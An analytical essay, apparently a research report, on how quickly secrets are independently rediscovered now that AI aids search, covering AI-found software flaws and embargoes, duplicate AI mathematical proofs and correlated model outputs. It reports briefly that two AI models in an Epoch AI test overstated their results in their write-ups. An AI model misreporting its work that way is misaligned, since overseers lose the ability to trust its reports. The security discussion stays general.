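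Bachmeyer argued that keeping a flaw private takes effort and slows the repair, because fewer people can work on it and they have to be careful where they discuss it. This is worth doing if the flaw stays secret. But a duplicate report means that a second well-meaning person has found the flaw, and an attacker could have found it too without reporting it. If embargoes delay fixes and no longer keep flaws secret from attackers, he argued, maintainers should refuse them for AI-found flaws and repair the code in public as fast as they can.

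Someone else may know about an embargoed flaw without everyone knowing. Suppose that a third of embargoed flaws have a second finder who reports them, and that for every twenty such finders there is one who keeps quiet and attacks. (The twenty-to-one ratio is invented, and nobody knows the real one.) About one embargoed flaw in sixty would then be in an attacker's hands before the fix is ready. Publishing immediately would give attackers all sixty. That could still be better if it cut the time to a fix from weeks to hours, but on these numbers the gain in speed would have to be very large.

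How easily others can find an AI-found flaw also depends on how the first person found it. Dahlman distinguished between someone who runs a small free model on a home computer and a company like Anthropic that spends tens of thousands of dollars searching the same code. Anyone can repeat the first search, but few attackers will pay for the second. A rule that covers every flaw found with AI ignores this difference. Maintainers could ask people who report flaws which model they used and how long the search took, although the answers would go out of date as cheaper models improved.

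Dahlman also doubted that dropping embargoes would speed up repairs. In his view, AI has made flaws easier to find without making them equally easy to fix, and AI models still often write insecure code. Maintainers already have more reports than they can handle. If every report became a public emergency, they would have to keep abandoning one repair to start another, and would finish fewer.

Another objection, raised by Bagnall, is that once a fix is released, AI models also make it easier to work out an exploit from the announcement or the repaired code. The period before users install a fix has always been dangerous. If more people can now exploit it, maintainers have more reason to coordinate so that all distributors of the software can release the fix at the same time. Bagnall thought this mattered mainly for opportunistic attackers with little skill; skilled ones could presumably work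 out the exploit without AI.

His point also weakens the compromise that ROI AI had suggested, which was to let maintainers work on a fix in public as long as they did not explain what it was for. That might have misled a casual reader in 2017, but in 2026 an attacker can ask a model to examine every change to a program and pick out the ones that look like security repairs.

Bachmeyer and Bagnall are worried about two different periods, before and after a fix is released. Embargoes should be shorter if attackers mostly find flaws for themselves before the fix, but if they mostly learn of flaws from the fix, coordination matters more, and that requires some secrecy beforehand. Both problems can get worse at once, and a short embargo that ends with a simultaneous release would partly address each.

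How early to announce a fix probably depends on the program. Bagnall has colleagues who seem to plan upgrades to one large system full-time, while their own desktop computers install other updates automatically. Announcing a fix early does little harm when users install it within hours, but it mostly helps attackers when installation takes months.

Some projects seem to have moved towards Stanley's position. On 20 May, Oracle's Alan Coopersmith wrote that other maintainers facing similar floods "seem to agree". He linked to the Linux kernel's instructions for reporting security flaws and to a talk about three programs that help computers look up internet addresses. Bagnall said Samba was getting by more or less as before.

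### Are attackers using the flaws that AI finds?

The company VulnCheck keeps a list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. For *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026), its researcher Patrick Garrity compared this list with 1,061 vulnerabilities that people had found with the help of AI. They came from his own record of Anthropic's disclosures and a similar collection at Berkeley. The list included 14 of them, or 1.3%, compared with about 1.4% of all vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026.

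The close match is partly luck, because with only 14 cases the underlying share could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%. The two percentages also measure slightly different things. Garrity calculated the 1.4% by dividing the number of flaws added to VulnCheck's list in those six months, including some published years earlier, by the number of flaws newly published in the same period. Still, if flaws found by AI were several times as likely as others to be used in attacks, the difference would probably have been visible in these figures.

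This is little evidence about Bachmeyer's fear, however. Garrity's 1,061 flaws were all found and published, mostly to get them fixed. They would not include a flaw that an attacker found with AI and kept secret. Many more finds have also yet to be published. Anthropic reported over 23,000 through Project Glasswing, which gives selected defenders early access to a powerful model, but Garrity could trace only 126 to published entries. He takes this as a sign of hype. It might equally reflect the shortage Dahlman described of people to check and repair flaws, in which case someone else could still find thousands of them independently.

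Garrity's figures on timing are more useful here, because if attackers were independently finding flaws during embargoes more often, a larger share of attacks should begin before publication. Instead, the share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of publication fell from 28.9% in 2025 to 23.4% in the first half of 2026. The median time from publication to known exploitation also fell, from 120 days to 80. Attackers seem to have become quicker after an announcement, as we would expect if Bagnall is right, though Garrity did not test whether AI was the reason. Attacks before publication are the hardest to detect, so some may come to light later.

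The number of published flaws rose by 45% compared with the previous six months, but attackers used about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, almost the same number as in 2024 and 2025. Garrity concludes that defenders have so far gained more from AI than attackers have. That fits his data, but the data end in June. According to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026), Project Glasswing began only in April, and the comparable programmes at Microsoft and OpenAI in May. Microsoft's regular security update for July covered 622 vulnerabilities, three times the previous record, set in June.

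## AI systems reaching the same result, and failing to

Repeated discoveries are easier to trace in mathematics than in software security. Mathematical papers carry dates, and many now state which AI system did what, whereas a maintainer who receives two reports of the same software flaw rarely learns whether the reporters used the same AI model or had heard the same rumour. During 2026, AI systems solved several open problems twice, and the people involved could discuss their methods fairly freely because none of the results was dangerous.

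A second solution is weaker evidence that the discovery was inevitable if the second team had learned something from the first, or if both teams depended on the same tool. The table grades five cases on that basis.

| Result | Who released it, in order | Time between releases | What the two sides shared | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient unclonable encryption | Ananth and Sahai; Ragavan | 3 hours 18 minutes | A talk, a model and earlier papers | Separate people, but barely separate searches |
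| VP ≠ VNP | Anthropic; OpenAI | About 4 hours | A famous question | Probably high for the proofs, low for the timing |
| The exponential-time hypothesis is false | OpenAI; Anthropic | Same day | A famous question | Probably similar |
| Planar unit distance problem | OpenAI; Anthropic | Anthropic followed OpenAI's announcement | The question, and news that a rival had solved it | Low |
| Navier–Stokes | Buckmaster and Alpöge (related results); OpenAI (full problem) | Hours | A rumour | Disputed |

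### One talk, one model, two papers

Nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. Unclonable encryption uses this to stop an interceptor from splitting a message into two versions that two people could both read once they learn the key. For a one-bit message, the two can always both be right half the time by agreeing on a guess beforehand, so a good scheme keeps their chance of both being right barely above one half. Earlier schemes were impractically slow, gave weaker protection or relied on extra assumptions.

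In July 2026 a speaker at the Simons Institute, a centre for theoretical computer science in Berkeley, presented the problem as still open. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* describes what followed. Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, had tried and failed to solve it a couple of years earlier. He gave it to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a newly released OpenAI system that runs four AI agents in parallel by default. Amit Sahai, a professor at UCLA, had heard the same question, and he and Prabhanjan Ananth of UC Santa Barbara gave it to the same system. They submitted their paper at 10:35 a.m. on 23 July, and Ragavan submitted his three hours and 18 minutes later.

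Neither team knew of the other, according to UCSB's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day*. They found out because one of Ananth's students was a friend of Ragavan's and heard about both proofs on the same afternoon.

The teams used the model differently. Ragavan let it work for two hours at a time, checking its progress and redirecting it between sessions. In the first few rounds it proved only that the two receivers' chance stayed below some constant greater than one half. He then pushed it towards a simpler kind of argument, and in the sixth round it found a complete proof. Ananth and Sahai used software built at UCLA that has a model pursue possible solutions and criticize them.

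They still ended up in almost the same place. Ragavan (2026), in *Efficient Unclonable Encryption from Pauli Eigenstates*, calls the two constructions and proofs "essentially identical" except for one step. His scheme limits the receivers' chance of both being right to

1/2 + 1/2 × √(2^*n* / (4^*n* − 1)),

where *n* is the number of quantum bits that carry the message. For 20 of them, this is about 50.05%. Ananth and Sahai's limit is slightly weaker because they drew keys from a set half as large, but the same general formula gives both limits.

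The two teams, which later merged their papers, had more in common than the model they used. In *Unconditional Unclonable Encryption*, Ananth, Ragavan and Sahai (2026) describe their conversations with the model as "concurrent and independent", but they also write that the work drew in part on the UCLA software and on a prompt that OpenAI had published on 9 July. The scheme was close to one that Anne Broadbent, of the University of Ottawa, had published with several collaborators earlier that year. Ananth remembered seeing it just before he posted the paper. Broadbent said that in hindsight it was an obvious thing to look into.

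A third group, Botteron, Designolle and Fawzi, wrote *Pauli Encodings & Unclonable Encryption* (2026), which analyzes a family of schemes that includes both of the others. They had the idea themselves in May, before the Berkeley talk, and used older models, some of them free versions, for parts of the work. They proved only partial security, while the two groups with the newer model found the full proof. That suggests the model made the difference, although the third group was also pursuing other questions and did much of the research without AI.

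If Ananth and Sahai had withheld their proof, the result would have stayed secret for only another three hours and 18 minutes. The overlap didn't surprise Ananth, who said of the model that "everybody has access to it". OpenAI, however, would probably have delayed both proofs if it had released the model a month later, much as the American funder of the two bird flu experiments could have prevented them.

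The two successes don't show that anyone with this model would have solved the problem, because nobody has counted how many others tried. Ananth says that when someone mentions an open problem, people now first check whether GPT can solve it. If twenty people in the audience did so, two successes would be a rate of 10%.

### Two proofs in one day, twice

VP ≠ VNP is a conjecture from the late 1970s about two ways to turn a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Larger tables also follow this pattern, with the determinant subtracting some of the terms that the permanent adds. Computers can calculate the determinant quickly, but the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that no comparably efficient method using only additions and multiplications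 exists for the permanent.

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released another about four hours later. *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two computer scientists, explains that Anthropic's proof splits the problem into two cases. One of them uses diagonalization, an old technique for constructing something that differs from every item on a list. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that OpenAI's proof looked similar to him, because both compress the problem in some way and finish with diagonalization. But the proofs differ at some key steps, according to 张 (2026) in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, a report from China's *Science and Technology Daily*.

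The proofs also give different results. For a table with *n* rows, Anthropic proved that the number of operations must grow at least as fast as 2 to the power of a constant times (log *n*)^(4/3). OpenAI proved a weaker bound, with an exponent of 5/4 instead of 4/3. If OpenAI had worked from Anthropic's paper, it would have had little reason to publish a weaker result. It also released a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. OpenAI therefore probably had its proof before it saw Anthropic's.

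*OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, a Czech news item (miho), describes the proofs as independently produced. That seems right for the mathematics, but the four hours between publications are probably not the true gap between the discoveries. A company with a finished or nearly finished proof will want to publish as soon as a rival does. OpenAI might have had its proof for weeks, or even found one before Anthropic did.

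The same thing had happened a month earlier with the exponential-time hypothesis, a conjecture that any method for solving a standard type of logic puzzle takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a faster method that refutes the conjecture, and that Anthropic later released its own paper. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) dates both announcements to 26 October.

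If two companies each solve the same problem on a random day within the same six months, the chance that they do so on the same day is about one in 180. Two same-day pairs in a month are therefore hard to explain by chance, even allowing for the many problems the companies were working on. Most likely one release prompted the other, or each company had heard that the other was close. The release dates show that two companies could solve the problem in the same period, but not how long either would have taken without the other.

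The similarity of the VP ≠ VNP proofs is also ambiguous. Neither company's proof used geometric complexity theory, a research programme that mathematicians had built around the gap between the permanent and the determinant. The direct route may have been easier, and any strong mathematician who persisted would have found it. Or AI systems trained on much the same literature may tend to try the same things, in which case the two companies would be less independent than two human groups, even though they built their models separately.

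A list of shared failures would help decide between these explanations, and part of one may exist. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) notes that this was under 10% of the problems OpenAI had given its system, which puts the total above 3,700. If another company's model solved a tenth of the same problems, and its successes were unrelated to those of OpenAI's system, about 37 problems would be on both lists. An overlap of 300 would mean that the second model had added little. Some overlap above 37 would be expected anyway, because some problems are easier for everyone.

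These results came from models that the companies had not released, but outsiders with a commercial model are not far behind. On the day of the VP ≠ VNP proofs, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a faster method for finding the shortest set of links that connects all the points of a network. Computer scientists had wanted such a method for decades, and Aaronson says that his wife, also a computer scientist, spent roughly two years on the problem. Khanna and his co-authors wrote that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had generated the main ideas with very little intellectual help from them. No duplicate of this result is on record, though anyone else who was close would have had a reason to stop once it was published.

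### What an announcement or a rumour adds

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. After OpenAI announced that its AI had solved this planar unit distance problem, Anthropic reported a solution too. Anthropic's report is good evidence that more than one company's system could solve the problem, but poor evidence that Anthropic would have solved it without OpenAI, because everyone knew from the announcement that an AI system could do it.

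An announcement can also reveal the answer without revealing the method. Someone working on an open conjecture must divide their effort between proving it and refuting it, but once they know the answer, they can put all their effort into one or the other. Using a model whose training ended before the announcement and cutting it off from the internet would help, but wouldn't make the second discovery independent, because the people who chose the problem would still have heard the news.

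A rumour is a weaker version of the same thing, and one seems to have played a part in the Navier–Stokes case. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids, and one of the Millennium Prize problems asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. OpenAI announced a solution on 8 September 2026. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that hours earlier the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted a statement about his progress with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and about his interactions with OpenAI. OpenAI says it started on the problem after hearing a rumour about related work.

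The overlap led to a dispute over how OpenAI had conducted its work. In Buckmaster and Alpöge's favour, they were already extending a research programme that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. They had also checked three results in Lean before OpenAI announced anything. If the rumour was about them, at least OpenAI's timing was due to their progress.

In OpenAI's favour, hearing that others are making progress is different from having their proof. OpenAI announced a solution to the full problem and formalised all of it in Lean. Buckmaster and Alpöge had held back a result about a version of the equations with weaker friction because its Lean check had not finished. OpenAI could hardly have copied a full solution from people who had so far announced only partial ones.

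How independent OpenAI's work was therefore depends on how much detail the rumour contained. If OpenAI heard only that somebody was getting close, it had a hint that the result was feasible, as governments did after the first hydrogen bomb test. If it also heard which approach was working, the rumour was closer to the British tip to France about which of the French candidate designs was right.

Even a vague rumour that contains no mathematics can be valuable to someone with a capable model, because it can show them which problem to work on. Suppose a company can afford 1,000 long attempts a month and has 1,000 famous problems to choose from. Each attempt on a problem that is within reach has a 1% chance of success. If the company spreads its attempts evenly, it has a 1% chance of solving a particular problem within reach that month. If a rumour persuades it to make 200 attempts on that problem,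 the chance rises to 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the attempts are independent of one another.

People could always act on rumours, but it took them longer. China needed nine months to find the decisive idea for its hydrogen bomb after the government set a target, and a mathematician who changes fields may need years to catch up. A company can start a model on a new problem the same day it hears a rumour. It can also pursue rumours that may be false, since a failed search wastes only computing time.

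Aaronson (2026), in *Every call*, takes rumours from the AI companies seriously because so many earlier ones about mathematical breakthroughs proved correct. He also writes that he has specific information about a coming breakthrough in theoretical code-breaking, and that it will not endanger any encryption now in use. He was trying to be truthful and responsible, and the reassurance is useful to the public. But it is hard to warn people about a secret result without also telling them that there is something to find, and anyone with a strong model and an interest in code-breaking now has a better reason to look.

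### A hypothesis that a laboratory had kept back

In each of the mathematical cases, the first team was working on a problem with no known solution. Another way to study rediscovery is to give an AI system a question whose answer somebody has found but not published. Google did this with its AI co-scientist, a group of AI agents that propose, criticize and rank hypotheses.

José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, had spent years studying how certain pieces of DNA that move between bacteria end up in very different species. His group had worked out that these pieces build their own protein shells but attach them to tails taken from various viruses. The tail determines which bacteria a shell can enter, so using different tails lets the DNA reach more species. The group had not yet published this when it gave the question to Google's system in early 2025. Two days later, the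 same idea was at the top of the system's ranked list.

Much of the answer was already in print, which is the main objection to the claim that an AI system found in two days what took a laboratory years. Penadés's group had published a paper in 2023 with a title saying that these pieces of DNA steal tails from viruses to spread, and the system had access to it. Penadés told *New Scientist* that everything had been published, though in separate pieces, which the system had put together.

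In 2023, the researchers still assumed that the DNA could use only tails from viruses infecting the same cell. They later discovered that it could also pick up tails from elsewhere. The system may have reached the right answer because it did not make that assumption. This is a real contribution, since an unnecessary assumption can hold up good scientists for a long time (in 1940, most physicists believed that nobody could separate enough uranium-235 for a bomb). But the system supplied only the last step of the discovery.

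The system also benefited from a question written by people who already knew the answer, and so knew which puzzle to ask about and which background mattered. They could also see at once that the first hypothesis on the system's list was correct. Another laboratory with the same list would have needed experiments to choose among several plausible ideas. The years that Penadés's group spent included those experiments, so comparing them with the system's two days is misleading.

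The test therefore shows that an AI system can combine published work into a conclusion that its authors had withheld. For secrecy, this may matter more than whether the system deserves credit for a discovery. Someone who publishes a line of research but withholds the final step should not expect that step to stay secret for long. One match cannot establish how often such systems succeed, and people are more likely to publicize a match than a miss.

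### A training method that two models missed

In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a test with a much less impressive outcome. Epoch AI asked two AI models to invent a better way to train AI models. Human researchers had recently found a good method that neither model had seen, so Epoch AI could measure how much of that method's gain each model achieved on its own.

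OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement over the starting point, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups.

Epoch AI also tried two newer models that already had information about the human method. They did better but still did not fully solve the task, so some of the difficulty must have been in making the method work. Similarly, Soviet scientists had a detailed description of the American atomic bomb and still took four years to build one, though the obstacles were very different.

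It would be easy to read too much into the low scores, because the test involved only one method and two models. It also set a high standard. The human method was one of the best recent products of a field in which thousands of people work, and most of them had not found it either. A fairer comparison would give several human teams the same starting point and budget, and 15% might then look respectable. But the best human method is the right comparison for judging whether someone else would soon rediscover a particular result, and nobody would have done so with these models and this budget.

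### The effect of checkable answers

GPT-5.6 Sol is the most useful comparison because it has both succeeded and failed. A version of it found a proof in unclonable encryption that specialists had sought for years, but GPT-5.6 Sol recovered only 15% of a recent improvement in AI training. The comparison isn't exact, because the encryption teams used the Ultra version, which runs several agents at once, and experts guided or organized its work. Still, the difference probably has a lot to do with the tasks, since a lack of general ability can't easily explain both outcomes.

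The encryption problem had an exact goal, which was to prove that the receivers' chance stays close to one half. People supplied that goal. Ananth and colleagues list the approach, the proof and the writing as work that involved AI, but not the research question. The other mathematical problems had all been well known for years. The training task also had a clear aim, but "find a better method" doesn't specify what the method should look like or when to stop looking.

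Being able to check results easily matters even more. In the rumour example, 200 attempts raised the chance of success from 1% to 87%, but only because the company could tell which attempt had worked. Lean does this for proofs. It can check thousands of them and rejects any with a gap, however confident the model's summary sounds. If each proposal needed a month of laboratory work, one laboratory would take more than sixteen years to test all 200, and extra attempts would mostly add untested ideas.

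Testing a training method is cheaper than a month of laboratory work, but each test still costs money, and the result can be hard to interpret. An apparent improvement may be due to chance or may disappear on a larger model. Somebody has to decide which experiments to run, which results to believe and when to abandon an approach. The overstated write-ups suggest that the two models were poor at these decisions. Lean would have exposed a comparable exaggeration in mathematics.

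The successes also involved human judgement. Ragavan saw that the model's early approach was improving too slowly and told it to try another. Without that advice, it might have kept making small reductions to the constant for many more rounds. But he could assess each round by reading the argument, without waiting for an experiment. Ananth and Sahai's software, which has a model criticize its own attempts, reached the same result with a different kind of guidance.

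The co-scientist case falls between the other two. Its question was clear, but only experiments could confirm an answer, and the match was obvious at once because Penadés's group had already done them. This affects what counts as a rediscovery. Someone can know that a proof is valid the day they find it, but may never act on a correct hypothesis that is listed among several wrong ones. Tabun may have been in the chemical literature for more than thirty years before anyone realized how dangerous it was.

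AI systems can still fail when a problem is clear and easy to check. The October release came from open problems in mathematics, and OpenAI's system failed on more than nine in ten of them. The cases also can't show which feature matters most, because mathematics combines exact questions, easy checks and no need for experiments. Software flaws are a partial exception, because searchers don't know where a flaw is or whether there is one, but a computer can often confirm a suspected flaw quickly. Maintainers are already receiving duplicate reports from people who use AI, which suggests that quick checking can make up for a vaguer question.

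## What the cases share and how AI access changes the odds

The proofs that AI companies duplicated in 2026 were harmless, but on 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed a duplicate discovery that could be dangerous. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published, they wrote that while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the American government and restricted access to the findings. They are keeping their methods and the exact dates secret.

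According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026), neither the companies nor the government has said which standards are affected or how badly. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that the problem lies in elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects web browsing, messages and banking apps. According to that report, Anthropic had known since at least October and OpenAI replicated the finding in November, so the lag may have been about a month. But people who replicate a finding usually know what they are looking for, and without dates or methods, outsiders can't tell how independent the two discoveries were.

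The companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, yet they withheld their methods. In effect, they accept something close to step 4 of the argument from independent discovery, that somebody will soon find any given dangerous technique, but reject step 5, that withholding it is futile.

The table compares this case with the main earlier ones. Finders had a "shared question" if both were trying to answer the same question before either succeeded.

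| Case | Independent finders | Lag | Shared question | Feasibility known | Leaks and links | Materials or skill needed for use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor formula, 1939–45 | At least 6 | A few years at most | Yes | No | Same prewar papers | Tons of very pure material |
| Hydrogen bomb idea | 2 to 5 | 3 to 16 years | Yes | From 1952 | Spies and fallout (disputed) | An atomic bomb and a weapons laboratory |
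| Danger of tabun | 1 | None found in 8 years | No | No | None known | A chemical industry |
| V-agents | 2 to 4 | A few years at most | Yes | Partly | Captured German agents | A chemical industry |
| Idea of public-key cryptography | 2 or 3 | 5 years | No | No | None known | Number theory and a computer |
| Differential cryptanalysis | At least 2 | 14 to 16 years | No | No | Traces in a published cipher | Expertise and a weak cipher |
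| H5N1 that spreads between ferrets | 2 | Months | Yes | No | Same funder | A virology laboratory |
| BUSBY's secret software flaws | 40% found again in 14 years | 6.9 years on average | Partly | In general | Rumours and earlier disclosures | Programming skill |
| Software flaws found with AI, 2026 | Several groups for some flaws | Days, for some flaws | Yes | In general | Similar models | Programming skill or a capable model |
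| Unclonable encryption, 2026 | 2 | 3 hours | Yes | No | Same talk and same model | Quantum hardware |
| Weaknesses in internet cryptography, 2026 | 2, by the companies' account | Perhaps a month | Probably | Unclear | Unclear | Undisclosed |

### What goes with a short lag

The best predictor of a short lag between discoveries is whether the finders were working on the same question. When they were, the next discovery usually took from a few hours to a few years, compared with at least five years when they weren't. Both patterns appear in public-key cryptography, where outsiders took years to think of the idea but only months to find a working system once the question was in print.

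The hydrogen bomb is the exception, because several governments had the same question and some took more than a decade to answer it. Most of that time passed before they made it a priority, and the years when they knew of the question but did little about it should be given little weight.

Knowing that a technique was feasible had less effect than the story of Ted Taylor's simple bomb might suggest. The hydrogen bomb designers knew their goal was possible and were still slow, while the people who solved the encryption problem took only hours without knowing it could be solved. Such knowledge may mainly help people persist, as with China's hydrogen bomb designers.

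When a technique requires scarce materials or unusual skill, this mostly delays its use rather than its discovery. Six groups found the reactor formula, but only Fermi's team got a reactor running during the war.

Eleven cases not chosen at random can't support much more than this. The fastest cases are also the most recent, and most of them involve AI and work that people can do on a computer. The V-agents and the influenza experiments also had short lags, though they involved neither AI nor a purely digital problem. A shared question is also easier to recognize after two people have answered it.

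### Secrets that leave no trace

Several of these cases, including both cryptographic methods from the 1970s, became public only because someone rediscovered the secret. Otherwise they would probably still be secret and missing from the table.

Counting only the secrets that were rediscovered makes rediscovery look more common and faster than it is. If 100 secrets each have a 2.5% chance of being rediscovered each year, other people will have found about 40 of them after twenty years. A historian who knows only of those 40 will conclude that others find every secret, after nine or ten years on average. The average for all 100 would be forty years.

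Two entries in the table did not become public through rediscovery. The Allies captured Germany's tabun, and BUSBY let researchers study its stockpile. Both cases suggest slower rediscovery than most of the other entries do.

The AI cases have a similar problem. People tell reporters about two proofs on one day, but hardly anyone announces that a model failed to find something. OpenAI's October release is a rare exception because it included the number of problems the system had tried.

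Some omissions bias the record in the opposite direction. A second finder such as an intelligence agency may also keep its discovery secret, while a terrorist group that found and used a new weapon would attract attention. The record is therefore probably missing more rediscoveries by states than by small groups that went on to attack.

### Searchers, effort and the chance of success

The rediscovery rate depends on how many people are searching (*N*), how many units of effort each applies in a year (*E*) and the chance that one unit succeeds (*s*). If every unit is independent of the others, the rate is

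1 − (1 − *s*)^(*N* × *E*).

If 50 researchers each spend ten weeks a year on a problem, and each week has a one in 20,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is about 2.5% a year. AI research assistants could let less trained people join the search, add weeks of work by running around the clock, and make each week more likely to succeed.

If the combined effect is the same as ten times as much effort, the annual rate rises from 2.5% to 1 − 0.975^10, or about 22%.

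| Period | Chance of rediscovery at 2.5% a year | With ten times the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.5% | 22% |
| 2 years | 5% | 40% |
| 5 years | 12% | 72% |
| 20 years | 40% | 99% |

This is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how much AI has increased the effort on any dangerous problem. The increase will be smaller wherever people have to wait for experiments. Suppose a quarter of the work on a problem is thinking and the rest is laboratory work. If AI makes the thinking ten times faster but doesn't speed up the laboratory work, the whole project goes only 1.3 times as fast, and the rate rises from 2.5% to about 3.2%.

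More effort also doesn't help if each unit of effort has no chance of success. With a larger budget, the two models that failed to match a human training method might have done better, or they might have kept repeating unproductive experiments.

The odds of independent discovery also depend on which topics the extra research covers. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) used a language model to identify research that relied on AI among 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not. But AI adoption was associated with a 4.6% narrower range of topics and 22% less engagement between scientists, as work moved towards the areas with the most data.

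If AI tripled output on slightly fewer topics, each remaining topic would get a little over three times as many papers. That estimate is probably too simple, since productive scientists may adopt AI sooner, and most of the AI in these papers was much less capable than a 2026 AI research assistant. An increase in papers per topic is still plausible. AI should raise the rediscovery rate most in fields with plenty of data and many researchers, and may barely raise it in neglected fields.

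### When searchers share a model

The formula assumes that each unit of effort has an independent chance of success, which isn't true when people search with the same tool. If a thousand people each had an independent 1% chance of finding the same result, the probability that they would all fail is 0.99^1,000, or about one in 23,000, so somebody would almost certainly succeed.

Now suppose all thousand people ask the same AI model, which either can find the result or cannot, and there is a 1% chance that it can. The chance that anybody succeeds falls from nearly 100% to 1%, but if one person succeeds, so do the other 999. This is an extreme case of correlated search, in which people succeed or fail together because they use the same tools or ideas.

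Both cases average ten finders. When people search independently, the secret almost certainly gets out, and about ten people learn it. The secret will probably hold if they share a model, but if it doesn't, a thousand people will learn it at about the same time and the first finder will have no useful lead.

Each new model is another chance to find the result. If developers release ten models a year and each has an independent 1% chance of being able to find it, the annual chance is about 10%. Newer models are usually stronger, so the true chance should rise over time. If this is right, rediscoveries would cluster shortly after new models come out. Both solutions to the unclonable encryption problem did come from a newly released model, although one pair of proofs is a single data point. If chances depend on new releases, a thousand failed attempts in one month are also weak evidence that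 attempts will fail in the month after a release.

Real searches fall between the two extremes. A model can give different answers to the same question, and its users guide it in different ways. How close searches are to the shared extreme depends partly on how similar the models are.

### How similar models' answers are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave a large set of language models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each. They converted every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how closely the lists matched, with 1 as a perfect match. Answers from different models had an average similarity of between 0.71 and 0.82. Answers from a single model were even more alike, with an average similarity above 0.8 for the same request in 79% of cases. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a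 river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these numbers exaggerate the problem, because two answers to the same request tend to score as similar even when they express different ideas. They found that 20% to 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real similarity remains. But neither study compared the models with people, many of whom would presumably also choose a river.

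Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 newer models, and "river" appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers. The rest included 23 comparisons that each appeared fewer than seven times. Most of the unusual ones came from answers that offered several metaphors. The researchers could get more varied answers just by changing the instructions.

Rare answers may matter more for rediscovery than the most common one. If an idea appears once in 750 answers, somebody who asks 1,000 times has about a 74% chance of getting it at least once. They would have to read every answer if they were looking for a poem, but a computer can often check the answers if they are looking for a proof or a software flaw. In those cases, even a repetitive model can be good for finding rare ideas.

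Tests with right answers are closer to research than metaphors are, and models also make the same mistakes on them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they often chose the same answer. In one set of tests, two models with no publicly known connection gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions they both missed. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, which suggests that having several leading models may add less variety as they improve. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) looked for the same effect between OpenAI and Anthropic models. It found some shared confident mistakes, but the sample was very small. One comparison had only 12 shared errors and was not statistically significant.

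*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a question wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

A searcher doesn't need a majority, however, because one success is enough. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this is weak evidence for the value of using a variety of models because the questions were multiple-choice. If each had four options, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time.

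None of these studies measured success at research. They are good evidence that a thousand users of the leading models are equivalent to fewer than a thousand independent searchers, but they can't show whether the equivalent number is five or five hundred.

### From discovery to harm

To cause harm directly, a finder must recognise that the discovery is dangerous, want to use it and be able to. Suppose that half of all finders recognise the danger, one in 1,000 of those wants to use it and one in ten of those can. One finder in 20,000 would then cause harm. (These figures are invented.)

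A discovery made by one person is very unlikely to lead to harm. But if a new model gives the same discovery to a thousand people at once, the chance that at least one of them causes harm is nearly 5%. Correlated search makes a discovery less likely in any given year, but more dangerous when it happens because many people make it together.

Multiplying the three chances also assumes that they are independent, which is reasonable for someone who finds a danger by accident but not for someone looking for one. A person searching for a weapon already wants it and will recognise it, so only the one in ten chance of being able to use it still applies. A handful of such people could pose a greater risk than thousands of ordinary researchers.

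Few groups outside governments seem to have tried to invent new weapons. Even Aum Shinrikyo copied a known nerve agent, which made sense for the cult because inventing one would have made its plan even harder. The incentive to invent would be stronger if people came to believe that a much easier method existed and an AI system could find it.

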